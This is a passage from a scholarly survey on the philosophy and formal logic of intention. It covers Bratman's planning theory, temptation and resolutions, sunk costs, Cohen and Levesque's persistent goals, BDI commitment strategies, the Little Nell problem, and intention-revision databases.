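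Suppose someone receives ten pieces of unsettling news in a year and loses 3 units of value each time she reconsiders. Switching would gain her 10 units in two of the cases and nothing in the other eight. If she always reconsiders, she gains 20 and loses 30, so she would do better never to reconsider. If she has a habit of reconsidering that leads her to do so in one of the two cases where switching would help and one where it wouldn't, she gains 10 and loses 6, which is better than either extreme. With this habit she misses the other case where switching would help, but on Bratman's account it is still reasonable for her to carry on in that case.

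Bratman also judges a habit by its effects on coordination. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans. Someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't treat every piece of news as an excuse to stop.

None of this justifies Nadia's drive over the pass. Bratman holds that carrying out an intention is reasonable if the person was reasonable in forming it and in not reconsidering it since, but Nadia was not reasonable in forming hers.

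The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had objected to a similar two-level theory in ethics, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. Suppose I made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. Smart thought that if I accept the rule about promises only for its good consequences, keeping this promise would be "superstitious rule-worship". Likewise, a person who values her habits only for their results seems to have no reason to follow them when she can see that the result will be bad.

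Bratman responds by limiting when habits can justify a choice. If someone finds it obvious that she would do better to reconsider, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she must reconsider. A theatregoer who finds that a ticket now costs a month's rent cannot defend buying one by saying that her habits usually serve her well. The toxin puzzle suggests that a habit without exceptions might sometimes have better results, so Bratman does not claim that every good habit already includes an exception for obvious cases.

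In 1992 Bratman conjectured that artificial planners may not need this limit. An engineer can work out which strategy of reconsideration will give good results over a machine's working life and build it in, with or without an exception for obvious cases. The engineer only has to justify the strategy, and never has to act on it while seeing that it will turn out badly. A person who reflects on her own conduct has to justify both her habits and each action.

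DeHelian and McClennen replied in 1993 that people and machines do not need different standards. They said that Bratman had misread McClennen's resolute choice as a two-level theory with no limit, that it too reduces Smart's problem, and that nothing in Bratman's central analysis of plans rules it out. Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its thinking, and Smith holds that stable intentions are a by-product of this scheduling. People also cannot override all their rules of reasoning by reflecting on them.

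Bratman's own argument suggests dividing agents instead by whether they try to justify both their general strategies and their particular acts. Smart's problem arises for any agent that does, including a machine that could do so, but not for a person acting from unexamined habit.

### A second beer

The theatregoer learned something new when she saw the price. Temptation can change what people want without telling them anything they did not know. Bratman's main example, which Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, treats as typical of the literature, concerns Ann, who likes good beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. If she has more than one beer, she cannot concentrate on the book. Bratman specifies only which evening she prefers at each time, but numbers make the pattern easier to see:

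| When Ann ranks the two evenings | One beer and a book | Two beers and no book |
|---|---|---|
| Before dinner | 10 | 6 |
| At dinner, after the first beer | 7 | 9 |
| After dinner | 10 | 6 |

Before dinner, Ann decides to have only one beer. She knows that she will come to prefer having a second and will later go back to preferring only one. Her wish for a second is not a compulsion. If the rational choice always depends on how she ranks her options when she acts, she should order the second beer. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe such conflicts as cases in which what seems rational given a person's beliefs and desires seems irrational given their resolution.

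Ann also faces a difficulty in making the plan at all. Under Bratman's *linking principle*, roughly, nobody should form an intention that she now believes she should rationally abandon when the time comes. If Ann accepts this principle and thinks that her ranking at dinner determines what she should rationally do then, she cannot rationally plan to stop at one beer.

Bratman keeps the linking principle but denies that the ranking at dinner always decides. The *no-regret condition*, as Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, states it, has two parts:

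1. if the agent sticks to her resolution, she will be glad about it at the end of the plan; and
2. if she does not stick to it, she will regret that at the end of the plan.

Ann meets both parts, so, other things being equal, she should stop at one beer even while she prefers another. Someone who had resolved to drink Kavka's toxin would meet neither part.

Richard Holton's explanation depends on Ann not reopening the question. According to Ginet's review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton takes a *resolution* to be an intention plus a second intention not to let expected temptations overturn it. He thinks weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. This fits Ann's case better than the usual definition, acting against one's own best judgement, because at dinner she may think a second beer is best. Holton extends Bratman's argument about habits to such cases. A habit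 of not reopening a question merely because an expected temptation has arrived is useful, so Ann is rational if she doesn't reopen it.

Holton distinguishes this from reconsidering a resolution, deciding that it would be rational to revise it, and not revising it, which he considers irrational. The two accounts agree about Ann if she asks for the bill without reconsidering, but disagree if she thinks the matter over, concludes that she would now prefer a second beer, and still doesn't order one. Holton must then call her irrational, but on Bratman's account she may be rational, because she expects to be glad of her decision after dinner.

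Holton supports this view with a military example. A ship's instruments show that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could wait and calculate the attacker's exact position, but other attacks are likely and will need attention, so the captain plans to fire missiles across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If the captain reconsidered at that moment, he or she would see that a single missile was enough, yet the plan is sensible because it saves time for other threats. It can therefore be rational to form an intention that one would rationally revise if one reconsidered it, provided one should not reconsider it.

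Holton also doubts that rational persistence requires later regret. Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. He keeps breaking these vows, and everyone loses trust in him. He would clearly do better to commit to one of the women. But if he has a contented nature, he won't regret breaking that commitment, so he fails the second part of Bratman's condition. If he has a discontented nature, he will be unhappy even if he keeps it, so he fails the first. Holton concludes that regret can be a sign of a substantial mistake, but does not make the choice a mistake.

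Ginet's own suggestion distinguishes Ann from the person offered the toxin without appealing to regret. Before dinner, Ann thinks that if she reconsidered at dinner, her new judgement would be wrong, so it is rational for her to hope that she won't reconsider. The person offered the toxin expects that if she reconsiders once she has the money, her new judgement will be correct.

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that resolutions can work as Holton describes. If the beer tempts Ann to drop her first intention, Liberman objects, it should tempt her equally to drop the second intention that protects it. According to Bruxvoort, Liberman replaces this second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which Ann has because she wants to be someone who carries out her plans. Ridge used a similar desire to reduce intention, but Liberman adds it to an intention. Bruxvoort replies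 that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since an athlete who follows a training plan too rigidly may get injured.

### Whether plans have norms of their own

Some philosophers think that having decided is no reason to carry on. Joseph Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram explains that on this view what matters is what is valuable, not what a person's ends happen to be. If a week in Lisbon would be worthwhile, its value gives Nadia a reason to renew her passport, but her intention to go gives her none. Since intentions never create reasons on this view, it cannot lead to bootstrapping.

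Kolodny's complaint about "psychic tidiness" is a similar challenge to the demand for consistency. If Nadia intends to take both holidays in the same week, a sceptic can say that she has good reasons not to pursue a plan that will fail and not to waste money on it. Pointing out that her intentions are also inconsistent seems to add nothing. Bratman finds an early version of this challenge in Hugh McCann's work.

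The sceptics have more trouble with a person who is incoherent about a bad plan. A burglar might intend to open a safe tonight and know that he must bring a drill, but not bother to bring one. He has no good reason to bring it, because he has no good reason to open the safe. Yet he seems to be making a mistake that is separate from the wrong of burglary.

John Broome can describe this mistake without implying that the burglar ought to bring a drill. Two requirements sound almost the same:

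- **Narrow scope:** if a person intends an end and believes a certain means to be necessary, then rationality requires her to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if a person intends an end and believes a certain means to be necessary, she intends the means.

Under the narrow version, the burglar must bring the drill once he intends to open the safe. Broome's wide version only forbids him to intend to open the safe and believe that he needs a drill without intending to bring one, so he can also satisfy it by giving up the burglary. It requires him to be coherent without treating his intention as a reason to bring the drill, but it leaves open what reason anyone has to be coherent.

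It also explains little about stability. Ferrero (2012) notes in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes a person has at the same time. Nadia could switch from Lisbon to the Pyrenees in April and back in May and still be coherent each month. Broome adds only a minimal requirement over time, which makes it irrational to lose an intention by forgetting it. Brian Hedden thinks a theory of rationality needs no requirements over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) answers that it needs at least one, a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans.

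### Governing oneself over time

Bratman concedes that the general benefits of planning do not settle what Ann should do on a particular evening. Saying that she shouldn't reconsider is not enough either, since people often reconsider a resolution and still keep it. In later work, Bratman looks for a reason to keep a resolution that people still have when they reconsider it.

A person governs herself at a given time when her choice follows from her practical standpoint (her plans, policies and concerns) and that standpoint is coherent enough to determine where she stands. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that people therefore normally have a reason of self-governance to make their intentions consistent and to intend the means necessary to their ends.

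Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, extends the idea with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he thinks neither value outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he cares about, so he governs himself on both occasions. But his later action does not follow from his earlier plan, and Bratman holds that he therefore governs himself less well over time.

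Bratman compares a person who follows a plan with people who act together, such as successive generations who build a cathedral. Each generation intends the work to continue through what the others do, and fits its plans to theirs. A person who carries out her earlier plan acts "together" with herself in the sense that she does much the same with her past and future decisions.

At dinner, Ann seems unable to govern herself fully whichever way she chooses, because ordering the second beer breaks with her plan and declining it goes against her present evaluation. Bratman responds by supposing that she also cares about governing herself over time. If this concern adds 3 to the value of keeping her plan, having one beer is worth 10 to her at dinner and having two is worth 9, so she can decline the second beer without acting against what she cares about. If the concern added only 1, she would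 still prefer the second beer, and Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh this concern.

This raises the bootstrapping problem again. A concern for self-governance worth 3 could make Nadia's drive over the pass reasonable, just as the supposed weight of her decision did. Bratman has an answer if she would regret the drive afterwards, because a plan that she expects to regret does not fit with her later attitudes. But if she would never regret it, her earlier decision can still be what makes the drive reasonable. Bratman accepts a "modest plan conservatism", and in replies to Andreou, Tenenbaum, and Velleman he maintains that appealing to self-governance over time need not lead to unacceptable bootstrapping. The appeal limits the problem to people who have this concern and to plans that they won't regret, but it does not remove the problem.

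Millgram objects that if planning is rational because it serves the end of self-governance, Bratman's argument relies on means-end reasoning, which Raz rejects. He thinks Bratman would do better to argue that without coherent plans there is no answer to what a planning agent thinks she should do. Millgram also doubts that most people have the end of self-governance, since they long for passions that will sweep them away, have children, take jobs under arbitrary bosses, and rearrange their plans by phone minute to minute. Finally, a battalion commander carrying out someone else's orders can be just as irrational as a self-governing person if he ignores the necessary means, and it would be strange if the two mistakes had different explanations.

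Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts Bratman's argument as applied to a single time but doubts that it extends over time. One reason for doubt is that following an old plan can look like taking orders. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and at noon goes and gets it. The person at breakfast seems to be in charge of the person at noon. Bratman can reply that the later self also endorses the plan, but Sartre's young man, who changes plans, endorses his new one just as fully.

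Someone who reduces intentions to desires and beliefs might treat Bratman's new end as the standing desire that earlier reductions lacked, since it would help keep Nadia's plan for Lisbon in place while her other desires varied. But this desire is about how her plans and intentions connect over time, so the reduction would have to explain what plans and intentions are without appealing to that desire.

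### Persistence and sunk costs

A person who sticks to a plan may instead be honouring *sunk costs*, past costs that she cannot recover. Suppose Nadia has paid €200 for a non-refundable flight to Lisbon. She now values a week in Lisbon at €500 and a week in the Pyrenees at €600, before travel costs. If the train to the Pyrenees costs €150, that trip is worth €450 to her, so she should go to Lisbon. The flight matters because she no longer has to buy it, but the price she paid is irrelevant. Bratman calls this a *snowball effect*, in which starting to carry out a plan creates new reasons to continue.

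If the train costs only €50, the Pyrenees are worth €550 and Lisbon is still worth €500. If Nadia then goes to Lisbon so that the €200 won't have been wasted, she is honouring a sunk cost. This is usually a mistake, but Thomas Kelly argues that it can be sensible to want one's earlier efforts not to have been in vain. Someone with that aim gains something by continuing. Bratman grants that the aim may sometimes be sensible but points out that it cannot explain willpower in general, since Ann may have put nothing but the decision itself into the resolution she made before dinner.

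An observer who sees Nadia board the plane cannot tell from that alone why she is going. The possible explanations differ in what she would have done in other circumstances:

| Why Nadia goes to Lisbon | If the ticket had been a gift | If she had compared the trips again | If she had paid for the ticket by mistake and never decided to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the better choice from now on | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon |
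| She has a habit of leaving settled questions alone | Lisbon | Pyrenees | Pyrenees |
| She does not want to waste the €200 | Pyrenees | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| She cares about following through on her plans | Lisbon | Lisbon | Pyrenees |

The observer would also have to know whether the habit is sound. On a single occasion, a person with good habits may act just like someone who never reconsiders anything. Over many occasions, the two differ in whether they reopen a question when they get important news. To judge the person's habit, the observer needs to know how much time and effort reconsidering would have taken and which other plans it would have upset.

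Above all, the observer has to know what Nadia believed when she boarded. If she wrongly thought the train still cost €150, she would go to Lisbon because it seemed the better choice, and her only mistake would be about the fare.

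## What formal logics of intention show

To judge whether Nadia gave up an intention too soon, we have to know her beliefs and aims and how they changed while she held the intention. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have written logics that represent beliefs, aims and intentions over time, mostly to specify how artificial agents should behave. Anyone who writes such a logic has to decide, at least for the purposes of the logic, whether intention reduces to other attitudes. They can define it using attitudes the logic already contains or add it as a separate attitude with its own rules.

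### Beliefs and goals as sets of worlds

Logicians usually represent belief with *possible worlds*, each of which is a complete way things could be, past and future included. Someone believes a statement if and only if it is true in every world that fits their beliefs. On Wednesday Nadia believes that the dentist is expecting her at four, so this is true in all the worlds that fit her beliefs. She has no belief about whether it will rain on Friday, so it rains that day in some of those worlds and stays dry in others. Similarly, something is her goal if and only if it is true in every world she has chosen to aim for.

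This method treats every agent as a perfect reasoner. A statement that follows from others is true in every world where they are true, so Nadia believes all the consequences of her beliefs and every theorem of mathematics. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. It is an awkward assumption for a theory of intention, since people need plans largely because they cannot work everything out. Such a logic can describe how an agent's attitudes should fit together, but it leaves out the thinking time that a plan saves.

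### Intention defined from belief, goals and time

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built intention out of belief, goals and time, developing an idea from their short paper *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987). Their main building block is the *persistent goal*. Nadia has a persistent goal that her tooth be filled if and only if:

1. she believes that it is not filled now;
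2. she has the goal that it be filled later; and
3. she keeps that goal at least until she believes that the tooth is filled or that it never will be.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in symbols. In a slightly simpler notation, it reads:

P-GOAL(p) = BEL(not p) & GOAL(later p) & [(BEL(p) or BEL(never p)) before not GOAL(later p)]

BEL means "she believes that", and GOAL means "she has the goal that". "A before B" means that B comes true only if A has come true first. The three parts of the formula match the three conditions.

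Condition 3 is too strict for many goals. Suppose Nadia wants to catch the 1.30 train only because of her appointment at four. If the dentist cancels, she still believes that she can catch the train, so she has to go on trying. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a goal that persists relative to a reason q, which in this case is that she has an appointment:

P-R-GOAL(p, q) = BEL(not p) & GOAL(later p) & [(BEL(p) or BEL(never p) or BEL(not q)) before not GOAL(later p)]

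She may now also give up the goal once she believes that the appointment is off. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, criticise the definition for leaving this extra condition, q, unspecified. If q is "I still feel like going", for example, the goal hardly binds her.

Intending an action is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a))

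The question mark tests whether something is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". In words, Nadia intends to do *a* if she has a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that she was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If she intends to ring the surgery and the phone in her pocket dials the number by accident, she has not done what she intended. To intend a state of affairs, such as having a filled tooth, is to have a persistent goal of having done something that brings it about. She must also have believed beforehand that some action of hers would bring it about, and must not have chosen that the action she actually took should fail to do so.

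### Posing problems, screening options and trying again

Cohen and Levesque meant their definition to capture the roles that Bratman gives to intentions. It captures some better than others, and it best captures how an intention leads someone to try again after failing. When Nadia misses the 1.30 train, she believes neither that she is home nor that she will never get home. An ordinary desire to get home could have faded at that point, but by condition 3 she still has the goal, so she has to find another way back.

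Creel and colleagues show how a repaired version of the definition screens out options. Suppose Nadia intends to have her tooth filled and believes throughout that if it is pulled, it can never be filled. Under the repaired definition, to fully intend to have it pulled and then filled, she must believe that both are about to happen in that order. She would then believe both that the tooth will be filled and that it never will be. The logic does not allow contradictory beliefs, so she cannot have this intention.

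The logic captures means-end reasoning less well. Creel and colleagues derive it by adding the assumption that agents do not put off their goals for ever. It follows that Nadia will eventually have a plan that she thinks will achieve her goal, unless she comes to believe that the goal is impossible. But Bratman's means-end coherence requires her to settle the means in time, and a plan for getting home that she makes on Saturday comes too late for her dentist appointment.

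### The filling and the pain

Nadia intends to have her tooth filled and expects it to hurt, but she no more intends the pain than Harman's driver intended to scratch the next car. Explaining why she intends the filling but not the pain is the *side-effect problem*, and possible worlds make it hard to avoid. In Cohen and Levesque's logic:

1. Every world that fits Nadia's beliefs and contains the filling also contains the pain.
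2. The worlds she has chosen are all among the worlds that fit her beliefs.
3. Every world she has chosen contains the filling.
4. So every world she has chosen contains the pain, which makes the pain one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque accept this result for goals but try to block it for intentions. Suppose the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic on Thursday, and Nadia stops believing that the filling must hurt. She immediately drops the "goal" of being in pain, though she believes neither that she has been in pain nor that she never will be. This goal was therefore not persistent, so she never intended the pain.

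Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if her belief changes at some point. If nobody mentions an anaesthetic and Nadia goes on thinking that fillings always hurt, the pain stays in her chosen worlds until she feels it. Condition 3 then holds, and she has a persistent goal of being in pain. Yet on Wednesday her attitude to the pain is the same whether or not the dentist mentions an anaesthetic on Thursday.

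Condition 3 describes what Nadia goes on to do, but her attitude seems to depend on what she *would* do if her beliefs changed. The same problem affects ordinary intentions. Imagine two women whose states of mind are identical on Wednesday. On Thursday, one gives up the dentist on a whim and the other does not. By the definition, only the second had a persistent goal on Wednesday. It seems more natural to say that both had the same intention and one abandoned it without good reason.

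### Singh's objections

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh derived several results from the definition that nobody would want. One concerns success. Suppose Nadia has a persistent goal that her brother win the lottery, and that whenever she believes he has won, she is right. Cohen and Levesque also assume that no goal lasts for ever. It follows that:

1. Nadia keeps the goal until she believes that he has won or that he never will.
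2. She does not keep it for ever.
3. As it happens, she never comes to believe that he will not win.
4. So at some point she believes that he has won.
5. She is right about this, so he wins.

None of these steps includes any action by Nadia. Creel and colleagues repair the argument with their assumption about not putting goals off. An agent with a goal must eventually form a plan unless she comes to think the goal is impossible. If she forms a plan and is right that it will work, she succeeds.

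Singh also showed that, under this definition, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose Nadia rings the surgery's bell, hears nothing, and wants to ring again. A persistent goal requires her to believe that her aim is not yet true, but the definition describes her aim as *having just rung the bell*, which is already true. Creel and colleagues reply that people act for the sake of some outcome. A lumberjack strikes a second time to deepen the cut, and Nadia rings again to get the door opened. If the definition includes the outcome, she can intend to ring again.

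Another objection is that the theory requires too much foresight. To satisfy an intention to carry out a series of actions, Nadia must believe just beforehand that the whole series is about to happen. If she is pursuing several intentions at once, she must know in advance how the steps of each will fit between the steps of the others. But people adopt partial plans because they do not know this. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intention. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about, with or without a full plan, and a strong intention adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will work. Nadia has a weak intention on Wednesday and a strong one when she sets off.

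Herzig and Lorini add that the definition doesn't require an agent's action to cause the result. Someone who wants sunshine and has breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sun to shine. They suggest requiring the agent to believe that other agents, including nature, will not bring about the result without her. They also report that the definition is too strong in one respect, because a person can intend a result and get somebody else to produce it.

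*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) reports that no later logic in this tradition adopted the definition, and that one textbook called the approach "the road to hell". It also cites a critique by Herzig and others, who point out that the theory never analyses the "other reasons" for which an agent may drop a goal. Creel and colleagues can answer several of these objections, so the objections do not show that every definition of intention must fail. But each answer adds a condition or an assumption to what began as a fairly simple idea.

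### Intention as a state of its own

Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman in treating intention as a basic attitude. Their *BDI* (belief-desire-intention) logic replaces desires with goals, which, unlike desires, must be consistent. Each world is a tree that branches towards the future. If Nadia is unsure of the facts, several trees fit her beliefs. The branches within each tree show what she could do.

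On Wednesday, a tree that fits her beliefs might have four branches for her journey home: the lift, the early train, the bus and the later train. Removing the branches on which she misses the dentist leaves a smaller tree that represents her goal, with only the early train and the bus. Removing the bus as well leaves a tree that represents her intention. She intends whatever is true in all her intention trees, so she intends to take the early train.

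Every tree that fits Nadia's beliefs must contain one of her goal trees, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree. But she may also have goal and intention trees that match none of her beliefs. This solves the side-effect problem even if she never doubts that fillings hurt. One of the extra trees can contain a painless filling, so the pain is not in all her intention trees and she does not intend it. The solution is neat, but Rao and Georgeff do not explain what this extra tree stands for in Nadia's mind, since she is certain that the filling will not be painless.

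Their agents also intend too much, because representing intentions as sets of worlds makes an agent intend every logical consequence of what she intends. If Nadia intends to have her tooth filled, she also intends that her tooth be filled or the town be flooded. Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack argued in 1993 that logics of this family, known as normal modal logics, do not suit intention. They also treated intention as basic, but represented it with something closer to a sentence than to a set of worlds.

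### Intending without expecting to succeed

Bratman's *asymmetry thesis* compares two ways in which intentions and beliefs can come apart:

| Nadia's state of mind | In symbols | Can it be rational? |
|---|---|---|
| She intends p and believes that p will not happen | INTEND(p) & BEL(not p) | No |
| She intends p and does not believe that p will happen | INTEND(p) & not BEL(p) | Yes |

Bratman's forgetful cyclist is in the second position. According to Leask, in *GROVE*, Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to goals. A rational agent's goals must be consistent with her beliefs, but she need not have everything she believes to be inevitable as a goal. Cohen and Levesque's logic does require this, so if Nadia believes that the earth is inevitably round, she must also have the goal that it be round.

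Rao and Georgeff's trees fit the case of the cyclist. If he intends to stop at the bookshop, he must believe that he stops on some branch, but he need not believe that he stops on every branch. The trees fit the other half of the thesis less well, because they show what an agent could do and what must happen, but not which option she will actually take. In the toxin puzzle, Nadia believes that she could drink the toxin and that she won't. The trees can represent only the first belief, so the logic does not rule out her intending to drink it.

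### Three strategies of commitment

Having taken intention as basic, Rao and Georgeff add rules for how long an agent keeps one. The rules share a pattern:

INTEND(inevitable: eventually p) → inevitable: [INTEND(inevitable: eventually p) until EXIT]

This means that if an agent intends that p will come about whatever else happens, then whatever happens she keeps this intention until she reaches an exit. The strategies differ in their exits:

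| Strategy | EXIT | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | She believes that she has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) or not BEL(optional: eventually p) | She believes that she has succeeded, or no longer believes that she can |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) or not GOAL(optional: eventually p) | She believes that she has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

If the dentist says that Nadia's tooth cannot be saved, a single-minded Nadia may give up her intention to have it filled. If she merely stops caring about the tooth, she may give up the intention only if she is open-minded. An open-minded agent can also give up what she thinks is impossible, because in this logic she cannot have it as a goal. Rao and Georgeff also mention a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about ends but single-minded about the means she has chosen for them.

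In this logic, agents can intend only what they believe to be possible. If Nadia is blindly committed to having her tooth filled, she keeps that intention until she believes the tooth has been filled, so until then she must also keep believing that it can be. She never persists while believing that she has failed, because blind commitment rules out that belief.

Another of Rao and Georgeff's rules is that an agent cannot keep an intention forever. A blindly committed agent must therefore come to believe that she has succeeded, and if her beliefs are true, she will have. This closely resembles the result that Singh objected to, and Rao and Georgeff admit that it holds whether or not the agent acts on her intentions. They also prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe she has succeeded if she does only what she intends and keeps her beliefs about what her actions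 lead to.

A separate rule for commitment accounts for how the two women can both intend on Wednesday to see the dentist but follow different strategies afterwards. Leask reports that, according to Singh, the earlier theory was faulty because it mixed what an intention is with how agents revise it. A reductionist could accept this, since a definition of intention can leave out the rules of revision.

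### Little Nell

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a planner that defeats itself. A villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley learns of this, sees that he has time to untie her, and forms an intention to do so. He is confident in his plans, so he believes that Nell will be safe. He then sees no point in intending to bring about what will happen anyway, so he drops his intention, and the train kills Nell. In McDermott's version, after Dudley drops the intention, he notices that Nell is in danger again, makes the same plan, and drops it for the same reason.

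The problem arises only for agents who are confident that they will do what they intend. The forgetful cyclist does not conclude that he will stop at the bookshop, so he is not tempted to think that no action is needed.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, Dudley rescues Nell because he may drop his goal only if he believes that she is already safe or never will be. Thomason (2016) argues in *The Little Nell Problem* that this rule makes agents too resolute. Suppose Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and then learns that a friend is bringing some. Alex should drop his intention, even though he has no beer yet and could still buy it. Thomason lists seven good grounds for dropping an intention, including a better opportunity and the loss of one's reason for wanting the goal, and finds only two of them in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Such stubbornness may suit a robot that takes orders, but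 it hardly suits an agent that sets its own goals. Alex could drop his goal if it were relative to a reason, in this case that there will be no beer unless he buys some, but someone has to supply the right reason for each goal.

Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley acts because he believes Nell *might* die, and that he still believes this after making his plan. Thomason replies that this gives agents far too many reasons. A share might go up or down, so an investor would have a reason to buy it and a reason to sell it. Alex would also have a reason to act, because Alex's friend might forget the beer.

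Thomason's own solution is a rule about what would happen otherwise, and its wording matters:

- *Drop the intention if the goal would occur even if you did nothing.* It is unclear what doing nothing is. If Dudley did not rescue Nell, he would be cooking breakfast.
- *Drop it if the goal would occur even if you did not act on this plan.* There are two equally good routes to the track. If Dudley did not take one he would take the other, so he would have to drop his plan for no good reason.
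- *Drop it if the goal would occur even if you did not act on any plan to achieve it.* Alex would still have beer, so he drops his intention. Nell would die, so Dudley keeps his.

Dudley can easily apply the last version. Before he heard about Nell, he had planned to make breakfast, wash up and read a novel, so he only has to ask what would happen to her if he did those things. The rule gives no clear answer if Dudley and a friend have each promised to rescue Nell if the other doesn't. Each can reason that the other will rescue her, and then that the other is reasoning the same way. Thomason does not count this against the rule, since common sense gives no answer either.

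The rule requires Dudley to separate what he expects because of his own plans from what he expects anyway. The belief that Nell will be safe has the same content whether it rests on Dudley's plan or on news that the train has stopped. A cognitivist must therefore consider what a belief is based on, as Marušić and Schwenkler do.

### Intentions as entries in a database

In 2009 Yoav Shoham proposed treating intentions as a problem of database management. A planner decides what to do and stores its decisions in a database, which has to keep them consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. Van Zee and colleagues develop this proposal in full. They define an intention as a pair (*a*, *t*), a commitment to do action *a* at time *t*. To show why intentions need times, they describe a household robot called Bobby. One version of Bobby abandons each task when it receives a new order.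 Another puts off every task until the last moment, when the shop is already closed.

The logic separates two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent does. *Weak beliefs* are what follows from the strong ones if the agent does everything it intends. Dudley believes only weakly that Nell will be safe, so a planner that uses only strong beliefs will still treat her as in danger and will not cancel the rescue. Alex can strongly believe that his beer is coming, because it will come whatever he does.

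Anyone who intends an action weakly believes that its effects will follow. She need not believe its preconditions will hold, but she must not believe they won't. Nadia can plan lunch at a restaurant without believing it has a free table, provided she does not believe it is full. Her beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if, as far as she believes, she could carry out all her intentions together. Van Zee and colleagues note that this is weaker than means-end coherence. Bobby's beliefs and intentions can be coherent even if he intends to cook dinner and has given no thought to buying the food.

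When news arrives, the database first revises the strong beliefs without regard to intentions, so that wishes do not count as evidence. It then finds a new set of intentions that obeys five rules:

1. The new set is coherent with the revised beliefs.
2. It includes the new intention, if the agent could carry that out on its own.
3. If all the old intentions fit with the new one, they all stay.
4. Nothing else comes in.
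5. No intention goes that could have stayed.

One of van Zee and colleagues' examples is easy to adapt to Nadia. She intends to see the dentist at four and have dinner at five. She then learns that she will not be able to eat after the dentist, and at the same moment she adopts an intention to see a film at five. These are her possible new sets of intentions:

| Possible set | Result |
|---|---|
| Dentist, dinner and film | Fails rule 1, because dinner and the film are at the same time |
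| Dinner and film | Fails rule 1 for the same reason |
| Dentist and dinner | Fails rule 1, because she cannot eat after the dentist |
| Dentist only, dinner only, or nothing | Fails rule 2, because she could see the film |
| Film only | Fails rule 5, because she could also see the dentist |
| Dentist and film | Obeys all five rules |

Suppose she had dealt with the news about eating before she considered the film. She would have had to give up either the dentist or dinner, and the rules allow either. If she had kept dinner, the film would then have replaced it. Under Rule 4, she could not have restored her plan to see the dentist, even though nothing clashed with it any more, so she would have ended up with only the film. Revising beliefs and intentions together can therefore keep a plan that she would lose by revising them one after the other.

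Van Zee and colleagues also prove a *representation theorem*, which describes every method of revision that obeys the rules. Each such method works as if it ranked possible situations by plausibility, moved to the most plausible ones that fit the news, and then applied a fixed way of selecting intentions. The theorem allows many ways of selecting them. The example method they construct gives priority to intentions scheduled earlier, so Nadia might keep a coffee at three and drop the dentist at four.

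Rule 2 gives a new intention priority over all the old ones, even if every old one must be dropped. Under Bratman's filter, by contrast, Nadia's existing plans count against a new one. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent has decided to accept the new intention before it enters the database. The resistance to reconsideration that makes Nadia's plans stable must then lie in that earlier decision, which the logic does not describe.

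The database also contains no desires. For example, Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but has money for only one of them. The two intentions are coherent if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to carry out both, Bobby will weakly believe that it is going to rob a bank, however much it would like to avoid doing so. Van Zee and colleagues would prevent this by giving Bobby a strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or by removing robbery from its list of actions. Leask's model includes preferences. It considers the ways of fitting the steps of several plans together, discards those that the agent could not carry out, and picks the one the agent most prefers. Because checking every combination may take too long, a bounded version checks only a sample.

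### What a definition inside a logic can show

Cohen and Levesque's theory does not by itself refute the strong claim that no complex of desires and beliefs is an intention, because their GOAL is not a desire. Nadia's desires for Lisbon and the Pyrenees conflicted for months, whereas in this logic she must be able to meet all her goals together. Herzig and Lorini describe the theory as a reduction of intention to *choice*, and say that desire is not its focus. Going to Lisbon becomes Nadia's goal only when it is true in every world she has chosen, so the definition assumes that she has already settled on Lisbon, which is what a reductionist has to explain. Even with its faults repaired, the theory would refute the strong claim only if someone could explain choice in terms of desire and belief.

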